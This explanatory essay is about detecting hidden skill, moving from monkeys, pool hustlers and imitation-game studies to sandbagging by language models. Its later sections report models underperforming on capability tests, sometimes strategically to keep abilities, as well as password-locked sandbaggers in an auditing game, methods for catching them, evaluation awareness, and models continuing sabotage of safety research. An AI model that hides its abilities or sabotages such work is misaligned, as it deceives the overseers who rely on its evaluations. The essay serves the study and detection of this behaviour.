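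Distraction is another possible explanation. In *Seeing the Experimenter Influences the Response to Pointing Cues in Long-Tailed Macaques*, monkeys had to follow a pointing gesture to find food. They did significantly better when a curtain hid the experimenter and they could see only the pointing cue. The researchers suggest that the visible experimenter had distracted or frightened them. The monkeys had no obvious reason to hide their ability from her, yet their results changed with her visibility much as the rhesus subordinates' did with the presence of their superiors.

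Even a score far below chance would be weaker evidence of knowledge in these monkeys than in a test for feigned memory loss. If dominant monkeys gather around the colour that leads to food, a subordinate that avoids them will end up at the other colour, whether or not it knows which is right.

A better test would vary what each animal can see. A subordinate could watch a dominant monkey through a one-way screen, having learned from experience that the dominant monkey couldn't see it. A subordinate that had been hiding its knowledge could then use it safely, while a frightened or distracted one would still do badly. Until someone runs a test like that, the rhesus results are good evidence that monkeys can perform badly despite what they know, but much weaker evidence that they meant to deceive anyone.

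## Whether experts and novices see through each other

Cassas took money from people who played worse than he did. A stronger player watching the same games might have noticed what his victims missed.

Novices know what being a novice is like but may not recognise a choice that only an expert would make. Experts recognise such choices but often misunderstand beginners. These gaps in knowledge also matter when a novice poses as an expert.

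### An expert before a novice

A novice can see whether a shot goes in, but may not see what the player was planning. Good pool players try to sink a ball and also to stop the cue ball, the white ball they strike, in a useful place for the next shot. Suppose that when a hustler misses on purpose, the cue ball still stops in a useful place 60% of the time, out of habit, compared with 25% of the time when a real novice misses. Each of the hustler's misses then provides, on average, about 0.27 nats of evidence that the player is a hustler, so about 11 misses would move even odds to 20 to 1. A novice who only counts the misses gets none of this evidence.

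In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested whether people who lack a skill can recognise it in others. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the lowest-scoring quarter and the 19 in the highest came back and graded five other students' tests without being told which answers were right. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole group's.

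The grades the low scorers gave were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and those the high scorers gave by about 1.8. The average correlation between grades and true scores was 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. If grades and scores are roughly normally distributed, a low scorer would pick the better of two tests about 62% of the time, compared with 73% for a high scorer. So the low scorers could recognise good work to some extent.

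The low scorers didn't correct their opinion of themselves after grading other people's tests. Before grading, they estimated on average that their own score was at the 61st percentile, when it was really at the 10th. Afterwards they put it at the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. The high scorers raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual position at the 89th.

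#### What the statistical criticism leaves standing

Fortune (2023) argues that asking people to compare themselves with their peers grossly exaggerates how much the lowest scorers overestimate themselves. Suppose every student guessed that they were at the 65th percentile. The lowest quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the highest quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5. In the grammar test, the errors were about 51 and 19 points. So this pattern can arise even if low scorers have as much insight into themselves as anyone else.

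The low scorers' error looks smaller when we count questions. They thought they had answered 12.9 of the 20 correctly, but they had answered 9.2 correctly.

This criticism doesn't apply to the grading task, where the students judged other people's work. Bad luck on the original test also can't explain why the low scorers graded less accurately several weeks later, because putting some students in the wrong group would have made the difference between the groups smaller. But the groups were small, and the difference in correlations only just reached statistical significance.

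Kruger and Dunning also tested what happens when novices learn the skill. They gave 140 students ten logic problems about which cards to turn over to check a rule. The 37 lowest scorers solved 0.3 problems on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students then read a short lesson on this kind of problem, while the others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task.

When the low scorers reviewed their ten answers, those who had read the lesson correctly judged 9.3 of them as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The group that read the lesson also lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0. Since the lesson came after the test, chance variation in the test scores can't explain the change. A lesson in pool would presumably take longer to have such an effect.

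The grammar test also differs from pool because its graders saw no results. A novice at a pool table can see who wins but has little else to judge by, and a hustler controls those results.

#### People with sight posing as blind

Novice judges know what it is like to lack the ability, which gives them one advantage over experts. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) studied people with and without sight, and in half of the experiment, people pretended to lack an ability they had.

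Eight blind and eight sighted people imagined crossing a street at traffic lights and described their thoughts aloud. Each did this once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine. The researchers measured accuracy with a sensitivity score, $d'$, which is zero for a judge who can't tell the difference. A judge who favours neither answer is right with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses this formula to convert the scores.

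| Judges | Accuracy when sighted people posed as blind | Accuracy when blind people posed as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 68% | 55% |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 63% | 58% |
| 136 other sighted people | 59% | 63% |

The blind judges were significantly better than the ordinary sighted judges at identifying sighted pretenders. They lacked the sight that the pretenders were hiding, but they could compare each description with their own experience. When they recognised a blind person, their explanations contained more comparisons and expressions of certainty than those of the other judges.

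Two of the descriptions show what they may have noticed. A sighted pretender mentioned listening to the traffic, finding the button and hearing the signal beep, all of which a sighted pedestrian might know. A blind person described lining up with the kerb, using cars in the nearest lane as protection from turning traffic, and waving a hand forward to warn drivers. Like the Hangman players who knew the word was PAPAYA, the pretender could work out what the situation required, but not everything that would have occurred to someone really in it.

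The comparison with hidden expertise is imperfect because crossing a street without seeing is also a skill, and Arsal and colleagues treat the blind participants as the experts in this part of the study. A real beginner at chess has no comparable practical knowledge that a pretender might leave out, so a beginner may be easier to imitate.

The judges also missed a simple clue, the length of the descriptions. Those by blind people averaged 338 words, while those by sighted pretenders averaged 184. If the lengths were normally distributed, a judge who called everything above 235 words genuine would have been right about 83% of the time. That estimate is optimistic because the cutoff comes from the same 16 descriptions it classifies, but it suggests the judges could have done better than 68%.

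### An expert before another expert

An expert can tell a good decision from a good result. A strong pool player might notice that the cue ball stopped in the right place after a miss, or that an opponent's misses always come when they do the least harm. The opponent can deliberately spoil the cue ball's position too, but has to remember to do it. Passing up a difficult shot, as Polsky's hustlers did, may also look odd to someone who can see that the player had set it up.

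Sport provides evidence that skill helps people see through disguised movements. In 2006, Jackson, Warren and Abernethy showed 14 skilled rugby players and 14 novices videos of players changing direction, sometimes after a deceptive movement, and asked them to predict which way the player in each video would go. The deceptive movements fooled the novices but not the skilled players. Both groups were more confident on the deceptive trials, so the novices had no warning that they were making mistakes.

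A rugby player who feints hides the direction of the next step but doesn't try to look unskilled. To see through the feint, a defender has to know how a body moves before it turns. Seeing through a hustler also requires knowing how badly real beginners play, which the experiment didn't test.

#### Suspecting honest beginners

Expert judges may wrongly accuse real beginners. Because of the curse of knowledge, an honest mistake may look too bad to be real.

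Suppose 60% of novices can answer a certain kind of question, but an expert judge thinks 90% can. The judge suspects that a concealing expert would get half of these questions wrong. A wrong answer should multiply the odds of concealment by only 1.25 (50% divided by 40%), but the judge multiplies them by 5 (50% divided by 10%). A right answer lowers the odds, but not by enough to compensate. On average, each answer from an honest novice gives this judge 0.29 nats of false evidence of concealment. After ten questions, the judge will typically have multiplied the odds that the novice is hiding expertise by about 18.

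Asking more questions makes this error worse, because the judge applies the same wrong assumption to each one. A judge who tested a few real novices first could avoid the error.

Working with beginners might also help people spot pretenders, but the evidence for that is weak. The specialists in the street-crossing study had taught blind people for 13 years on average. They were slightly better than other sighted people at identifying sighted people who were pretending to be blind, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample of 39 specialists was too small to rule out a real advantage. Even with their experience, though, the specialists were not very good at spotting the pretenders.

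None of these experiments asked strong players to pick out other strong players who were posing as weak. Hustlers do get recognised, but often by reputation, as in the poolrooms Polsky studied, where regular tournaments made players' results known. Recognising a hustler this way doesn't require noticing anything suspicious in their play.

### A novice posing as an expert before an expert

A novice can't play like an expert for long, but may be able to talk like one. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they distinguish it from being able to do what experts do, and hypothesize that someone who has learned only an activity's language could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

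The Imitation Game tests whether a judge can tell a member of a particular group from someone pretending to belong to it. The judge sends written questions to both people without knowing who they are, then has to say which is which. Judges usually ask six to eight questions, which they make up themselves.

The first games of this kind involved colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges who talked with them about colour couldn't distinguish them from people with normal colour vision. Most people have much less experience of hearing those with perfect pitch talk about notes. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which reports the games, concludes that people who know a group's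 language well can pass as members, while judges can identify those who don't.

#### A sociologist posing as a physicist

Collins tested himself in gravitational-wave physics, a field that takes years to learn. He had spent nearly a decade among physicists who study these waves, which are tiny distortions of space that their detectors try to measure. He answered questions as if he were one of the physicists, and he passed.

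The conditions of the test helped him somewhat. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. The judges had to concentrate on the substance, and nobody asked who had supervised his doctorate. Collins and Evans acknowledge these limits and say that the game may set too high a standard for most researchers who study a specialist group.

In 2000, Collins was able to argue a technical point with Barry Barish, the director of a project to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, so the larger machines only needed the extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light in the detector. Barish said it hadn't, and agreed that the new arrangement could introduce new noise, though he considered this an engineering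 problem.

To raise that objection, Collins had to know which detail of the prototype mattered. Someone who had only memorised answers would probably have had nothing to say at that point. Follow-up questions are therefore a good way for an expert to test a claim of expertise, and a fixed list of questions is much less useful.

#### Blind people posing as sighted

The evidence from blind and sighted people is less consistent. In an earlier Imitation Game that Arsal and colleagues describe, Collins and Evans had sighted people pose as blind before blind judges, and blind people pose as sighted before sighted judges. The blind participants were more successful. The researchers attributed this to blind people spending their lives among sighted people, while most sighted people have little contact with the blind.

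Arsal and colleagues expected the same result but didn't get it. As the table shows, sighted judges would be right about 63% of the time when blind people posed as sighted. One possible reason is that seven of the eight blind participants had been blind from birth, and the eighth from the age of three. A sighted person can close their eyes to get some idea of what crossing a street without sight would be like, but someone who has never seen can't do the reverse. Like the sighted person, an expert posing as a beginner has some experience to draw on, having once been a beginner, although people often misremember what they used to know.

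Differences between the two experiments could also have affected the result. In the earlier game, judges compared two people and chose their own questions, whereas in the later one they assessed a single description and couldn't ask anything. The earlier analysis also treated all the results as independent, even though some people had taken part in several roles. Settling the matter would take a larger experiment with the same pretenders in both formats.

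Members of a group do not always judge pretenders better than outsiders do. In the late 1980s, Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at detecting men who posed as women. Collins and Evans suggest that men and women know each other well enough that any difference would be small, and that the early games were too imprecise to measure it. With a later version of the game, judges of both sexes did better than chance.

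### A novice posing as an expert before a novice

A novice who claims to be an expert is probably least likely to be caught when the judge is also a novice and neither has to perform. The judge may not know which questions to ask or which answers are wrong. In the street-crossing study, blind judges were the only group whose accuracy was not reliably above chance when blind people posed as sighted. They may still have had some ability to tell, since the study's margin of error allows for an accuracy of up to about 61%.

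Clear explanations may make the problem worse. Collins and Evans warn that a good account of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. A novice who follows an explanation easily may overestimate both the speaker's knowledge and their own ability to check the explanation.

A novice judge can do much better by asking for a demonstration. With the success rates from the first section, a judge who watches a novice try to perform as an expert needs about six results on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the claim of expertise. Identifying an expert who shows 60% accuracy takes about 150. In both cases the judge needs to know the success rates and tell a success from a failure, but doesn't need to understand the game.

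A poser has good reason to avoid performing, so a refusal should make the judge suspicious. A hustler doesn't have this reason to refuse, because playing badly supports the false claim of low skill.

### One performance or a long record

Judges in all four pairings often have to decide after seeing someone only briefly. Research on lying suggests that they won't do well. In 2006, Bond and DePaulo combined studies in which about 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether others were lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

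These judges tended to believe people, as did those in the street-crossing study. That study's statistical model implies that its judges believed about 72% of the genuine descriptions and 51% of the pretended ones. The people who watched pretend games of Battleship and Hangman were even less accurate overall, at 51%.

At Bond and DePaulo's rates, an observer's judgment that someone is lying multiplies the odds that they are by only 1.2. If one stranger in ten is a hustler, and an observer decides after one conversation that a stranger is lying about their ability, the probability that the stranger is a hustler rises from 10% to about 12%.

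If a judge combines several independent observations, the sensitivity score grows with the square root of the number of observations. We can therefore estimate how many the judge would need to be right 90% of the time.

| Judge and task | Accuracy on one observation | Observations needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge, sighted person posing as blind | 68% | 8 |
| Specialist, sighted person posing as blind | 63% | 15 |
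| Other sighted judge, sighted person posing as blind | 59% | 34 |
| Average judge of lies | 54% | about 160 |

A knowledgeable judge can therefore reach a decision much sooner, but a less knowledgeable one can partly make up for it with more observations.

Repeated impressions of the same person are rarely independent. Someone with an honest face will look honest in every conversation, and a nervous person may look dishonest in every one, so a judge may know little more after ten meetings than after the first. Separate decisions in a game are more likely to provide new evidence, because each one poses a different problem. An expert posing as a novice has to decide each time what a novice would do, and a mistake may stay in the record after observers have forgotten how convincing the expert looked.

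A record can also show patterns that no single performance can, such as the Battleship pretenders' lack of variation between games, or a player winning more often when more money is at stake. A novice who knows nothing about cue-ball control could find the second pattern by writing down the stake and the winner of each game.

The judge may have to lose money to get this information. If the expert in the earlier example with 40 decisions held back only on the $1 ones, an opponent would have to lose most of the $20 ones before becoming fairly sure. Other people's records of the player cost the opponent nothing, provided the player has used the same name.

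## Language models that underperform on tests of ability

Developers test the abilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before releasing them. Some of these tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems. A high score leads to stricter safeguards, so a developer in a hurry might prefer a low one. Cassas had a similar incentive in the poolroom, where losing earned Cassas a handicap.

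A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, but it may also come from poor testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks with a limit on how much text it could process. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card, a safety report on the model, results were still improving at the limit.

A model may also score lower because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra got 63% right, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But when OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%.

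### Who arranges the failure

A model may sandbag, or conceal what it can do, because a developer trained it to fail safety tests. A developer could also cause this by accident, by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only suppressing it. Or the model might do badly because that serves a goal it is pursuing.

*Below-Chance Blindness* credits van der Weij and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2024 that leading models can underperform selectively when told to. It also cites work by Meinke and colleagues in which some models underperformed strategically without being told to.

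GPT-5 also sometimes underperformed in tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model did so to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved, so underperformance can't always be clearly classed as arranged or chosen.

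Some models underperform clumsily. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% when instructed to do badly on a multiple-choice test. Like always picking the left-hand option, favouring certain positions tends to produce a score near chance. A test for below-chance scores would therefore miss it, but an observer could notice the lopsided choices.

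Deliberate underperformance may be harder on programming tasks than on other tasks. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models stated in their written reasoning that they would underperform, then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that having to write code that runs makes such an intention harder to carry out.

### An auditing game

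*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough test of detection, a game between two teams of three or four researchers. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, and three decoys that did not. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

Both sandbaggers were "password-locked": they performed below their ability unless their input contained a trigger. The trigger gave no help with the task, so an improvement of at least ten percentage points with it showed that the model already had the ability. The auditors didn't have the trigger, but they could compare each model with a small one that they knew to be honest.

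The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
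| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers and underperformed more broadly than the other. In the second phase, they were right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak.

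Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 of the five right on average, and one or none right about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the methods are worse than guessing. The percentages are also a poor guide to what the auditors believed. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence because, to win, they had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%.

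### Ten ways to look for sandbagging

The researchers tried ten methods. They tested three of them (the sandbagging probes, the added noise and the sparse autoencoders) only after learning which models were which, so success with these three is weaker evidence that they would work in a real audit.

| Method | What the testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Read the model's answers for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised suspicion of honest models |
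| Prompting | Change the instructions and look for large gains | Honest models often gained as much |
| User personas | Have the model write the user's messages and look for admissions | Sandbaggers admitted no more than honest models |
| Deception probes | Look for internal activity linked to dishonesty | Picked out Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Sandbagging probes | Look for internal activity linked to deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
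| Noise | Disturb the network slightly and see if scores rise | Small and unreliable difference |
| Sparse autoencoders | Split internal activity into parts that people can interpret | Some suspicious signs, but a risk of false alarms |
| Training on the same test | Train the model on one correct solution | Restored both sandbaggers but improved some honest models |
| Training on a different test | Train on one test and check for gains on another | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
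| Training against refusals | Train the model to answer requests it would refuse | No gains |

#### Reading the answers

Reading transcripts had worked better in a practice game with simpler models. One sandbagger in that game was trained on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. For the main game, the first team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model.

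One question listed furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. With its trigger, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar listed the trombones and "four chairs" as one item each and answered 8. The weaker model, which also counted the trombones as one item, answered 6. Cedar made the same kind of mistake as the weaker model even though it had never trained on this set of questions.

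Honest models came under suspicion for poor reasons. Baobab, for example, scored 49.9% on a difficult science test, where the small reference model scored 30%. An AI system used to read the transcripts flagged Baobab's score as a possible deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong, because it was so close to half.

Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors could compare it with an honest copy of the same model, but they expected a larger model to be more capable and became suspicious when Yew wasn't. An expert who overestimates what beginners can do would similarly accuse them of performing badly on purpose.

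#### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that scores a model's internal activity. The auditors trained theirs on examples of a model playing either an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, and later analysis showed that they were lower when its trigger was present. This was better evidence than anything in the transcripts, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives also raised the scores on Baobab and Oak, and Oak's scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it wasn't.

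Adding noise to a network might disrupt whatever is holding back its performance. Taylor and colleagues divided a model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. Taking the best of several scores tends to raise the ratio even for a model that isn't sandbagging. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagging case would show a larger gain than a randomly chosen non-sandbagging case only about 66% of the time.

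### Why recovery is easier than proof

The most effective method was training a model on a single correct solution from the test in question. This restored Cedar's performance on every test, which is how the auditors caught it. The method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it.

The same treatment raised Baobab's score on the science test by ten points, and the reference model gained ten points on a set of reasoning questions. In noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves in the example.

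Suppose 90% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones improve by at least ten points after seeing one solution. An improvement that large then triples the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in ten is sandbagging, the probability that a model is sandbagging rises from 10% to only 25% when it improves that much.

An evaluator deciding on safeguards may not need to know whether a model was hiding its ability. If safeguards apply from a score of 60%, and training raises a model from 50% to 65%, the evaluator should apply them whether the model was hiding its ability or the first test was poor. The possibility that training improved an honest model does little harm to this decision, but it makes an accusation of sandbagging much less certain.

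The size of the improvement from training isn't a reliable measure of how much ability a model was hiding either. Oak's trigger raised its score on the hacking tasks by 13 points, while training raised it by almost three times as much.

*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the research, argues for continued work on detection because a model that deliberately underperforms may also behave deceptively in other ways, which recovering one ability wouldn't reveal. The institute also notes that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model.

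Recovery may be harder outside the game. A password-locked model follows a rule that its makers trained into it, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model pursuing its own goals might resist further training. For open-ended work such as research, testers may have no perfect solution to train the model on. Training on an easier test wouldn't necessarily help, since it didn't improve Oak's performance on the hacking tasks. But a model that had to reason about when to underperform, as Cedar and Oak did not, might reveal in its reasoning that it was doing so. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, so others may respond differently.

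### Imitating a struggling student

Cedar's errors were convincing because it had a real weaker model to copy. Researchers in education want models to imitate weaker people, usually students, for harmless purposes. Trainee teachers can practise on simulated students, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes work that uses simulated exam answers to estimate how difficult questions are.

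A student who adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and denominators separately gets 2/5, a wrong answer that follows from a common misconception. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on artificial examples that link wrong answers to misconceptions. They kept the two consistent, so that each misconception leads to its wrong answer and can be inferred from it. Models trained this way were better at predicting the wrong answer a given misconception would produce, and at inferring the misconception from an answer.

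This is easier than imitating a student across a whole test, because the model starts with the misconception and only has to apply it. To imitate the student, it would also have to miss the questions that student would miss and vary its mistakes as real students do. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires simulated programming errors to match ones that students really make and to cover enough different kinds.

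A simulator can make realistic errors without reproducing their variety. Suppose 20 students get the fraction question wrong, 12 of them by answering 2/5 and the other eight in various ways. A simulator that always answers 2/5 makes a real student's error every time, but never makes the other eight students' errors. Chess programs that always play the most likely human move have a similar fault.

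A simulated student also has to stay wrong for as long as a real one would. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), the student should correct an answer only when the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception behind it. If the teacher only says "check your multiplication", the student who answered 2/5 has no reason to change that answer. A simulator that immediately switches to 5/6 is using knowledge the student doesn't have, much as the Hangman pretenders did.

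*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to the simulated student's character, which should stay the same from task to task. A student who claims to have a short attention span shouldn't reason carefully for several pages. Real students may rely on hints and get worse when the hints stop, whereas a model might apply what it has just learned everywhere at once.

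### What evaluators reported in 2026

Recent system cards contain little evidence that models choose to underperform. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had tested that didn't sandbag on any of the relevant tasks. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it scored 99.6%.

However, the model often seemed to recognise the test. Its reasoning showed clear awareness of being evaluated in 52% of the samples with that incentive, compared with 0% without it, and sometimes named the test as one for sandbagging or deception. Even if all the wrong answers came from the other 48% of samples, the model still got about 99% of those right. But it may sometimes have recognised the test without mentioning it. People may also perform normally on a memory task if they realise that it is a check on malingering.

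OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model's accuracy also didn't drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the model might be less aware of being tested or might mention it less. In one sandbagging test, the model completely misunderstood what the test was measuring in about 70% of samples, so its good behaviour there is hard to interpret.

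AISI looked for a related problem, in which models deliberately do poor work when helping with AI safety research. It found no confirmed cases when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on such research unprompted. When AISI started GPT-5.6 Sol partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. The rate was the same for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4.

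To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was underperforming on purpose, Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and similar signs. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to do this without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will remain true of later models. Cedar shows that a model trained to underperform can produce innocent-looking transcripts, but doesn't establish that a model could do so without special training.

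The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, includes a test of whether models can underperform when told to. On questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 84.8% correct to 68.9% when told to do badly, losing about one in five of their correct answers. On a software-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't underperform even when told to. These results are little evidence of whether the models would underperform without being told to.

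Apollo also tested Astra for deception, but had only three days. At one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra can be trusted. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.
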